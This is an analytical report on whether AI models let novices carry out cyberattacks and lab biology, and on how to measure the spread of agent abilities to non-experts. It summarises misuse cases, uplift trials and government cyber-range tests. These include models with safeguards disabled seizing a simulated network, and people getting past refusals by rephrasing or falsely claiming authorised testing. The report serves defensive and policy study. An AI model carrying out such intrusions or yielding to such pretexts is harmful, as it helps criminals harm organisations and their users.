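### What low-skilled criminals have done with AI

The best-documented case comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of an organisation's network. The break-ins took place in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. AWS rated the attackers' own technical ability as low to medium. They used at least two commercial AI services to plan the work and write their tools, and AWS judged that an operation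 this large would previously have needed a bigger and more skilled team.

The attackers got in without needing any flaw in the firewalls themselves, because owners had left the firewalls' management pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login step. At several organisations they copied the complete database of staff logins. They also went after backup systems, which is often a step towards ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. AWS does not report any ransom demands.

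The attackers mostly failed against systems whose owners had taken basic security measures. In their notes, they recorded repeated failures against patched services and described one victim's main systems as "well-protected". When the AI's plan did not match what they found, they could not fix it, so they moved on to easier targets. They also kept their plans and their victims' data unencrypted on a server that anyone could reach, which let Amazon see the whole operation. Investigators probably catch more careless attackers than careful ones, so published cases may make AI-assisted criminals look clumsier than they are.

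Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) includes two cases of people who seemed unable to do the work without Claude. One was a UK seller who offered ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the encryption or fixed faults alone. The case study describes the product and its advertisements but no buyers or victims, so it shows that a low-skilled person could make and market ransomware, but not whether anyone was harmed.

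The other case involved North Koreans who used false identities to get remote jobs at Western technology companies and earn money for the regime. North Korea used to train such workers for years, which limited how many it could deploy. According to Anthropic, people who can't write basic code or a professional email without Claude now pass the interviews and keep the jobs. Around 80% of their Claude use was consistent with already having a job, so they kept relying on it after being hired.

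The report's main case fits the argument less well. One person used Claude Code to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding ransoms of more than $500,000. In its summary, Anthropic stresses that AI helps criminals with few technical skills, but it calls this criminal sophisticated. The case is better evidence that AI lets one capable person do the work of a team.

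In a later and larger Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounts for about 8% of its variation.

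These figures only partly support the third premise. The score measures how worrying an account's activity was, and an attack can score highly without succeeding. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough recorded activity to classify, so people who tried once and gave up are probably missing.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for an attack, usually by writing or disguising malicious programs. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, where an attacker has to adapt to conditions that differ from the plan. Guru and colleagues did see more low- and mid-skilled people attempting live operations in the second half of the year.

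### Novices as attackers

None of these cases shows what the same people would have done without AI. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The researchers work with RAND, a non-profit research organisation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted simulated attacks, and half of them could use leading AI models of 2025.

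AI made no statistically significant difference to most of the results. On the easiest of the three attacks, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues treat this as limited evidence that novices gain more. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. AI helped most on the first few questions, where it may have given novices some basic skills and a reason to keep going.

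In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), the same team, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, gave the challenges to an agent, Claude Code, running two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Participants in the earlier trial had eight hours. The researchers put no real security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

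Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anybody who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. Their test supports a slightly narrower claim, because no novices took part. The researchers knew every challenge had a solution, and they could recognise a stalled process. Also, nobody defended the simulated targets.

Even so, the gap between what an agent can do alone and what a novice can get from it is probably smaller for these attacks than for the photo server. The attacker in a challenge has a goal that fits in one sentence and can see at once whether the attack worked. A family needs a server that is private and has working backups, and may not think to ask for either. Attackers can also move on after a failure, as the group Amazon described did by trying the next firewall, while a family could lose its only set of photos.

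Competition records provide weaker evidence in the same direction. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* reports that contestants began solving time-consuming problems faster, and that participation grew in categories where novices had rarely succeeded. It identifies AI help as the most plausible main cause. In 2026, some contestants directed agents at the competition itself, and the agents submitted wrong answers faster than a person could.

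### Biology in the laboratory

AI has helped novices much less with physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could search the internet, and half also had the strongest models available in mid-2025 with the safety filters off.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology questions and programming tasks that they could complete at a computer, and found a much larger effect.

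| Novices' success | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Computer-based biology tasks | about 5% | over 17% |

In the computer-based study, novices with AI were about 3.4 times as accurate as those without it. The reported figure of "4.16 times as accurate" is a ratio of odds. On one test, which asked for long written answers about virology, novices without AI did about as well as those with it.

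The laboratory result does not rule out a benefit from AI. So few people finished all the core tasks that the trial could not have reliably detected AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6 times. When the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

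Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got the details wrong on a task that required choosing specific materials.

The trial's novices had some advantages over the people Amodei worries about. Most were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and the researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory. But they used models that were already old when the results appeared, and a current model would probably make fewer of those mistakes. It still could not handle the equipment for them, just as an agent can't rewire a beginner's sensor board.

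### Breaking into a hardened network

Attacking a computer network requires no physical work, and agents have improved at it faster than their testers expected. AISI's earlier test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with weak defences and a planted 32-step attack route. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, in April 2026, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

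AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra took administrative control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did the same in 11 runs, and an unrelated technical fault ended its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

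Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models received only the goal and had to work out how to reach it. Several conditions limit what these results imply about real attacks.

| Condition in the test | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| AISI had turned off the models' safeguards | The public versions have guardrails against this work |
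| Automatic protection ran, but nobody responded to alarms | A security team has hours in which to notice a run this long |
| A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start | An outsider would first have to get in |
| Some built-in Windows protection was off | A real network may have it on |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Most organisations' networks look quite different |
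| The models had one narrow goal | Stealing data or extorting money takes further steps |

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the setup error started the models from "a position of assumed compromise". The models still had no login details, but the test gives little information about whether they could have broken in from outside.

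The simulated network was harder to attack than real ones in some ways, because it had no forgotten old machines and no staff to trick. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

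The most important detail for an unskilled attacker is that the model needed only a goal. The median run cost $168, which would stop few people. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and a novice can't simply turn off the safeguards on OpenAI's public service. Haigh expects comparable open-weight models to appear during 2027, and those safeguards will matter less once they do.

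### Experts may gain more

AI may help skilled people more than novices. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day hacking contest in which 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents. Hack The Box, the company that published the results, found large gains for experienced teams and poorer results for less skilled ones. The RAND trial instead estimated larger gains for novices. RAND assigned the tools at random, which makes its comparison fairer, but its estimates were too uncertain to settle the question.

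The argument from numbers doesn't depend on novices gaining more than experts. Suppose the tool in the example above also doubles each expert's output from 10 break-ins a year to 20. The total rises from 10,000 to 40,000, and newcomers still account for two-thirds of the increase.

Most of the damage could come from a few capable groups rather than from many novices. An espionage campaign that broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries received the highest score in Anthropic's data, 100 out of 100. Its operators had built their own software around Claude Code so that the agent could carry out the stages of an attack on its own. In that case, watching such groups closely would prevent more harm than keeping novices out.

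### Skill may not be what limits crime

Many attacks never required much skill. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the NCSC's report for the year to August 2026 found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as a deceptive email or the misuse of a valid account. Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* reports that Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said in April that models like Mythos were "not finding new attacks", only exposing more weaknesses.

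Amazon's case partly supports this objection. Anyone patient enough could have tried common passwords on exposed firewalls without AI. AI mainly saved the attackers labour, letting one person or a small group cover 55 countries. In that case, the number of attacks each criminal can make may matter more than the number of criminals.

Before AI, criminals without technical skill could buy ready-made software. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers depended on such programs even to exploit known weaknesses. An agent can now write and run one on request, so these attackers no longer need a supplier.

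North Korea's remote workers are the clearest example of a lack of skill limiting harm. The regime already had willing people and a way to collect the money, but the need for training limited how many workers it could use. Lone beginners have none of that support, so organised groups that can recruit unskilled people may benefit from easier access sooner than individuals.

Official counts can't settle the second premise. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks that year, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. Such totals don't separate attackers by skill or show how many people considered a crime but gave up because it was too hard.

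### Defenders have the same tools

An agent that finds a weakness for an attacker can also find it for the system's owner. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British government pilots have used leading AI models to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that testing only for attacks leaves out this benefit.

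The benefit will not reach everybody equally. An attacker needs only one weakness, and a defender who finds it still has to install a fix, often on a machine people are using. Even professional software teams are often slow to do this, as the exposed Jenkins servers showed. Old equipment may have no fix available.

Better defence at large organisations could also push attackers towards small ones. The group Amazon reported on left well-protected networks for softer targets, and Kendall warned businesses in a letter that criminals would do this. A clinic with no technical staff could be worse off even as the average network gets safer. Well-meaning owners who build insecure software with agents also create more soft targets.

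### Restricting the strongest models

AI companies can keep their models' most dangerous abilities from the general public. Anthropic does this by selling two versions of one model. According to its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Later that month, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

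The best argument for restricting access is that it most affects novices, the group behind the argument from numbers. An expert can work without the model or rephrase a request until it gets through, but a novice who is refused may not know what else to ask. In the RAND trial, half the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts, which slowed them down. Restriction also gives defenders a head start. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos first to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software.

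Filters don't stop all misuse, though. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study belonged to people who had been misusing its ordinary products, sometimes well enough to worry the company. The extortionist of 2025 falsely claimed to be doing authorised security testing. Strict filters also hinder honest defenders. Anthropic now runs a verification programme so that security professionals can continue their work, but a volunteer who maintains one small program may never apply.

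The main weakness is that one company's restriction works only until someone else offers the same ability. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI increased its testing of the safeguards and later sold the model to the public. Open-weight developers are some months behind, and nobody can recall their models once they are released.

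A government could try to impose limits on every developer, but this would be much harder than controlling nuclear weapons, since anyone can copy a model file. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that they were enforceable partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium.

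### Building defences before the ability spreads

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for accepting that dangerous abilities will spread and using the time before they do, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner* describes this buffer as the period between the first demonstration of an ability and wide access to it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had proposed a similar aim in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, that of reducing the harm a given ability does at a given level of diffusion.

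This approach works whether the attacker is a novice, an expert or an agent acting alone, and it doesn't depend on keeping a secret or on every company behaving well. Amazon's report is some of the best evidence for it, since ordinary patches and closed-off services stopped a group that had AI help at every stage. Most of the NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy test was of this kind. Haigh told organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, install patches within hours, protect administrator accounts and keep tested backups.

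Defenders may have too little time to prepare, and nobody knows in advance how much they will have. AISI expected no model to beat its hardest network until after 2026, but two did so before the year ended. The NCSC expects open models of similar ability in 2027, which gives a hospital perhaps a few months to replace ageing equipment it has intended to replace for years.

Unskilled attackers should take longer than skilled ones to benefit, because somebody first has to package the ability in a form they can use. This delay is fragile protection, because one person with access to a model could supply many buyers. The British ransomware seller, for example, was offering a finished product on criminal forums.

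People also have to use the time. Horne blames "years of technical debt" and a failure to set up even basic protection, and Haigh admits that none of his advice is new. The owners of the 600 firewalls could have turned on a second login step long before anyone used AI to look for those firewalls. UK ministers have promised to strengthen protections, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objects that the plans contain no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

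### Open access with safer defaults

A third approach leaves powerful agents available to everyone and tries to make their default behaviour safer. The agent would keep a new server private unless its owner chose otherwise, require a second login step, and schedule updates without being asked. People setting up a photo server, a clinic's booking system or a volunteer project would get the same tools as a large company's security team.

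At its best, this approach would reduce the number of easy targets that low-skilled attackers rely on. Each entry point in Amazon's case was a setting that a better default could have changed. The approach also avoids refusing millions of harmless requests to stop a few dangerous ones, and nobody has to decide who counts as a legitimate user.

The main weakness of better defaults is that they restrain only people who leave them unchanged. Someone who wants to do harm will change the setting or choose an agent that lacks it. They also do nothing for the firewalls and servers that people have already installed.

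Developers of open models have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data to create limits that are harder to remove. In October 2026, AISI found that this worked in open protein models and was selective in what it removed. But further training may undo the effect.

The best approach depends on the harm. For break-ins like those in Amazon's report, safer default settings and quick patching would probably prevent more than restricting the newest models, because the attackers succeeded with ordinary commercial AI and weak passwords. No simple settings change protects people from biological threats, and vaccines and disease monitoring take far longer to put in place than a software update. The case for restricting models is therefore strongest in biology, even though the laboratory trial found little sign that the models of 2025 had turned novices into a threat.

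## How should the spread to non-experts be measured?

Measuring how far system tasks have spread to non-experts requires three numbers: how much an agent raises a beginner's chance of success, how far the beginner still trails an expert, and how many people end up with something that works. Existing evidence mostly covers the first two. The third also depends on how many people try and on the state of their servers months later, and nobody has measured either.

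### Uplift, skill gap and reach

In the formulas below, P(success | novice with agent) stands for the probability that a novice who has an agent completes the task.

- Uplift = P(success | novice with agent) − P(success | novice without agent)
- Remaining skill gap = P(success | expert with agent) − P(success | novice with agent)
- Reach = population × share with access × share who try × share who succeed × share whose result still works safely later

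An agent can help beginners and still widen the gap between them and experts. In the photo-server example, households without a tinkerer went from 0% to 30%, while those with one went from 20% to 90%. If we treat the tinkerers as the experts, the gap grew from 20 to 60 percentage points.

The figures for reach are also invented. Suppose 1,000,000 people would like a photo server, and 60% of them have access to an agent. Of those with access, 5% try to set one up, 30% of those who try succeed, and half of the finished servers still work safely later.

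1,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 4,500 people

| Change to one term | Reach |
|---|---|
| None | 4,500 |
| Success rate doubles to 60% | 9,000 |
| Success rate reaches 100% | 15,000 |
| Share who try rises from 5% to 20% | 18,000 |

Persuading one in five to try an agent would add more people than making the agent never fail. A better benchmark score can raise the success rate if the gain carries over from expert instructions to a beginner's request, but it does not change the other terms. Benchmark gains alone are therefore weak evidence of diffusion. Similarly, Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of advanced AI, told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that an amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

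Economists already model the share of tasks AI can affect separately from how often people use it for them. In the mildest scenario that Korinek and colleagues model for 2030, AI affects a fifth of the economy's tasks and people use it in a fifth of the cases it could handle, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026). It would then do or assist with about 4% of the work.

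The terms in the formula also affect one another. People talk about a better agent, so more people try it, and the later users may be less skilled than the first. If the share who try it rose to 20% but the success rate fell from 30% to 20%, reach would be 12,000, compared with 18,000 if the success rate had stayed at 30%.

Reach should not be the only measure, for two reasons. In the first calculation, 4,500 other people got a server running that later broke or became unsafe, and strangers may be able to see some of their family photos. Reach also includes people who would have managed without an agent. If 5% of the 30,000 who tried could have done so, the agent accounts for 7,500 of the 9,000 initial successes.

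### What the instruments count and miss

| Instrument | What researchers can count | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Tasks an agent completes from a finished instruction | The user, and everything the user forgets to ask for |
| Controlled trials | The difference an agent makes to similar people | Whether anyone would try without being asked |
| Session records | What users and agents do together | People who never started or who left, and what happened afterwards |
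| Token counts | How much computing people use | Whether the result worked |
| Surveys | What people remember and believe, including non-users | Faults that people don't know about |
| Incident reports | Harm that somebody noticed | Harm that nobody noticed, and the number of attempts |

Only a trial can measure uplift, because only a trial has a group without the agent. A benchmark comes closest to measuring the first term of the skill gap, the expert's chance of success with an agent, because experts wrote the instructions. Its estimate could be too low, because no expert steps in when the agent goes wrong, or too high, because somebody prepared the machine beforehand.

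Session records can show users improving over time even if no one learns, because people who fail early are more likely to leave. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, or 3 to 4 points after adjusting for the kind of task and other factors. Practice may explain the difference, but so may early dropout, and Anthropic acknowledges that it does not observe people who left.

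Token counts are a particularly bad measure for system tasks. In TerminalWorld, failed attempts used far more text than successful ones, so a beginner whose agent keeps failing would look like one of OpenAI's power users. Token use also varies widely with the kind of output. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) reports that conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many.

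Surveys can include people who have never used an agent, unlike company records, but they are weaker at measuring skill. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, 68% said they were learning more with AI, and people who handed over whole tasks said so about as often as everyone else. Most experiments, however, have found that people understand less of the work an AI did for them. Anthropic notes that its respondents were judging themselves, so their answers do not rule out a loss of skill.

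Incident reports list cases without the total number of users or attempts, so they can't show how common such incidents are. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, according to NDTV Profit. If the next edition listed twice as many cases, criminals might have doubled their efforts or Anthropic might have improved its detection. No comparable report exists for home servers, and few families would know where to report a failed backup.

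### How Anthropic calculates its Economic Index

Anthropic takes a sample of conversations and has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each one. According to Anthropic, the answers yield five measures: the complexity of the task, the skill involved, the purpose (work, education or personal), the freedom the user gave the AI, and success. Claude also matches each conversation to an entry in O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks that make up each job. Earlier editions drew on a single week, but for the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic sampled conversations every day and added a label for what each one produced.

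Anthropic (2026) compares countries by dividing each country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Denmark scored 2.1 in the January edition, so its residents used Claude about twice as much as its working-age population would predict.

This score measures how unevenly people use Claude, not how much they use it. If everybody in the world doubled their use, every country's score would stay the same. The score also counts conversations rather than users, so one programmer with 100 conversations adds as much as 100 families with one each.

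Forecasts based on the index have been unstable. In January, Anthropic estimated that use per person would even out across US states in two to five years, about ten times as fast as major 20th-century technologies spread. It based this estimate on only three months of change and warned that the spread might be slower. In March, Anthropic lengthened the estimate to five to nine years.

The index comes close to measuring capability overhang for paid work. For each occupation, Anthropic compares the share of tasks that a language model could do in theory with the share it has seen people do with Claude. The June edition added the share that workers say AI could do, which was below the theoretical share and above the observed one.

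That comparison doesn't apply to the photo server. O*NET lists tasks that people do in their jobs, and setting up a family's photos isn't one of them, so Claude would probably classify the conversation under computing. The June survey would also miss a household that used Claude for one evening and got what it wanted, because Anthropic dropped respondents with fewer than five sessions over a few weeks. About 30% of the remaining 9,700 people worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women.

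Daily sampling could help measure the spread, because home projects tend to happen on days off. Anthropic found that personal use of its chat and office products rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. In Claude Code, the topics that gained most at weekends included AI agent design, quantitative trading and gaming. Anthropic doesn't name home servers among them, but it could publish the weekend figures for system tasks without collecting new data.

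### How Microsoft estimates AI use

Microsoft tries to count people in its diffusion reports, which comes closer to measuring reach. In the latest report, 18.8% of the world's working-age population used a generative AI tool in the second quarter of 2026, up from 17.8% in the first, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 73.3%. The rate was 28.8% in the richer "global north" and 16.2% in the south.

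The method comes from Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. They multiply three things.

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of population with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

For the first term, the researchers measure how many Windows users visited any of 19 AI sites or apps, counting only people who share diagnostic data and use Windows for at least 90 minutes a month. Many people in Europe refuse to share this data. If a country's sharing rate is below the world average, the researchers blend its figure with the global one, so a country with half the average rate gets the midpoint between its own figure and the world's.

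The next step is to estimate how many people have a computer or tablet, using the number of active Windows devices and Windows' share of the market. The last step is to add phones, assuming that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same proportion as ordinary web traffic.

In a hypothetical country, 30% of Windows users visit an AI site and the device term is 0.5, so 15% of the population use AI on a computer. If phones carry 1.2 times as much web traffic as computers, 18% use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues assume that the two kinds of use are independent, so they subtract the 2.7% (15% × 18%) who would do both and estimate that 30.3% of the population use AI.

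People who use AI on a computer are surely more likely than others to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to inflate the result only slightly. But in the invented country, the total would fall to 18% if everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone.

Other evidence suggests that the figure is too low for the United States. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts American use at 31.3% for the whole first quarter, while polls found that 50% of adults in March and 65% in May had used AI in the past week, even though the polls included people over 64, who use AI less. One likely reason is that Microsoft's data come mainly from Windows and its own products and only partly capture use on Apple devices, as The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) notes.

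The figures for China are even less reliable. Misra and colleagues reported that use there had risen from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular model in January 2025, and thought the growth seemed likely to last. Microsoft's figure for early 2026 was 16.4%. Use may have fallen, or Microsoft may have too little data from China to tell.

The bigger problem in measuring non-experts' use of agents is deciding what counts as use. Microsoft does not distinguish a single visit from daily use, according to Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe* (2026). The 19 tools in the 2025 list include ChatGPT, Claude and Character.ai, but no coding agent. Microsoft also tracks how often developers upload code changes, and reports that these uploads rose 78% in a year. Uploads are closer to agent work, but they miss a family that uses an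 agent to set up a photo server and never uploads any code.

The reports are most useful for separating access from willingness to try AI. In the 15 countries where the fewest people are online, Misra and colleagues found that 9% of the working-age population used AI. Among those with an internet connection, the share was 23%, slightly more than the 20% elsewhere. In Pakistan, it was 10% of the working-age population and 33% of those online. The people who get online first in a poor country are probably unusual, so later arrivals may be slower to try AI, but this is still the best evidence on any single term in the reach formula.

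### Which terms have an estimate?

| Term | Closest published evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success, novice with agent | Claude Code sessions by novices: 15% verified, 77% at least partial | People chose to be there, and an AI model rated the result |
| Success, novice without agent | 25% average score on the radio-sensor task without GPT-4 | Participants were engineers and computer scientists |
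| Success, expert with agent | About 90% on an older command-line benchmark; at most 33% verified in Claude Code | The two numbers measure different things |
| Share with access | 18.8% of working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026 | Counts use, mainly of chatbots |
| Share who try a system task | None | – |
| Share whose result still works safely later | None; 91% of 200 live apps written by agents had security flaws | Owners' skill unknown, and no follow-up |

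The remaining skill gap has the most direct evidence, from the Claude Code records. Good trials have measured uplift in other fields, but there is no comparison group of true beginners for home servers and microcontrollers.

Two of the terms in reach have no data, and they may matter more than the rest. These are the share of people who try and the share who go on to use what they made. The success rate for novices lies somewhere between 15% and 77%, a fivefold range. If the share who try could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, to use hypothetical limits, its range would be fiftyfold. Companies lack data on continued use too, since Anthropic can't tell whether people use what Claude Code built or throw it away.

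### A trial with real beginners

A single study could measure uplift, the skill gap and the last two terms of reach. Researchers would recruit adults from the general public and screen them with a short practical test, such as finding a computer's address on a network. Asking people to rate themselves would let in too many who tinker with computers, and judging their skill afterwards from the session would confuse skill with success.

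Researchers would randomly assign beginners to work with a current agent or without AI, and give the same agent to a third group of experienced people. Everyone would get identical old computers, identical boxes of parts and the same tasks. The instructions would describe a need in everyday words, because working out the full specification is part of the participant's work.

| What the participant hears | What the researchers check without announcing it |
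|---|---|
| "Show the photos on this computer on everyone's phone." | Can an outsider open them? Does the backup restore a photo? |
| "Let our club's members see each other's phone numbers." | Does the list load without a login? |
| "Warn me before the greenhouse freezes." | Does a warning come when the sensor gets cold, or when it comes loose? |
| "Water the tomatoes when the soil is dry." | Does the pump stop if the soil sensor falls out? |

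The person making these checks should not know who had an agent. Participants would use sample photos and made-up phone numbers on a private test network, so that an exposed server would harm nobody. They would keep the equipment at home for a month, during which the researchers would ask them to unplug everything once, to simulate a power cut, and would release an update for one of the programs. The researchers would then repeat the checks and explain to each participant what had gone wrong.

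The trial would still not show how many people try these tasks on their own, because researchers would have told the participants to try them. A population survey could measure that by asking whether people had done something concrete in the past year, such as setting up a server or programming a device at home, and then whether an AI had helped. Asking only about agents would miss people who don't know they used one. If 1% of adults had done such a task, a survey of 10,000 would find about 100 of them. Anthropic could add the question more cheaply, since it already links survey answers to usage records, but it would reach only Claude users.

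### Cost, ageing and the group without AI

A first round would be affordable. If 10% of beginners succeed alone and 30% succeed with an agent, about 60 people in each group would give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pay, equipment and staff time might cost $700 a person, as a rough guess, or $126,000 for three groups of 60. The AI would be one of the smallest expenses, at perhaps 50 cents a task.

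Comparing one generation of models with the next costs more because the differences are smaller. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 350 beginners with each model, or $490,000 at the same rate. New models also come out faster than anyone can recruit participants, follow them for a month and publish. Continuously enrolling about 30 beginners a month would suit this pace better than one large trial. Each new participant would get either the newest agent or a fixed older one, which should run on an open-weight model so that it stays the same throughout.

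The tasks will also become outdated. Developers may train on them once they are public, and a program or sensor the study relies on may disappear. The researchers could keep two tasks unchanged for years and replace the others each round, publishing each task only when they retire it. Unlike Terminal-Bench, this study would not need harder tasks as agents improved, because its purpose isn't to rank them. If 95% of beginners could set up a safe photo server, that would show that the ability had spread to non-experts.

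The hidden checks need more care because attackers change their methods, and a server that passed one year may not be secure enough to pass the next. Researchers should report results from the old and new checks side by side for at least one round.

Keeping AI away from the comparison group is the hardest part. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, and many of the tutorials they link to may be AI-written too. Participants at home can also use AI on their phones. Suppose the true success rates are 10% without an agent and 30% with one, but a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses an agent. That group would then score 14%, and the measured uplift would fall from 20 percentage points to 16.

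Supervised sessions on a laptop that blocks AI services would prevent most of this, but they would be less natural. The group would also need good printed instructions, like those in the phyphox course, or the uplift would look too large. People who know that others have an agent may give up sooner, so the researchers should count everyone who drops out as a failure in the group they started in.

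Only the uplift measure depends on the group of beginners without AI, so the researchers could include that group every second or third round and still track the skill gap and the month-later results each time. As agents get built into phones and search boxes, beginners without AI will become rarer, and the comparison with the fixed older agent will better reflect the choice a household has.
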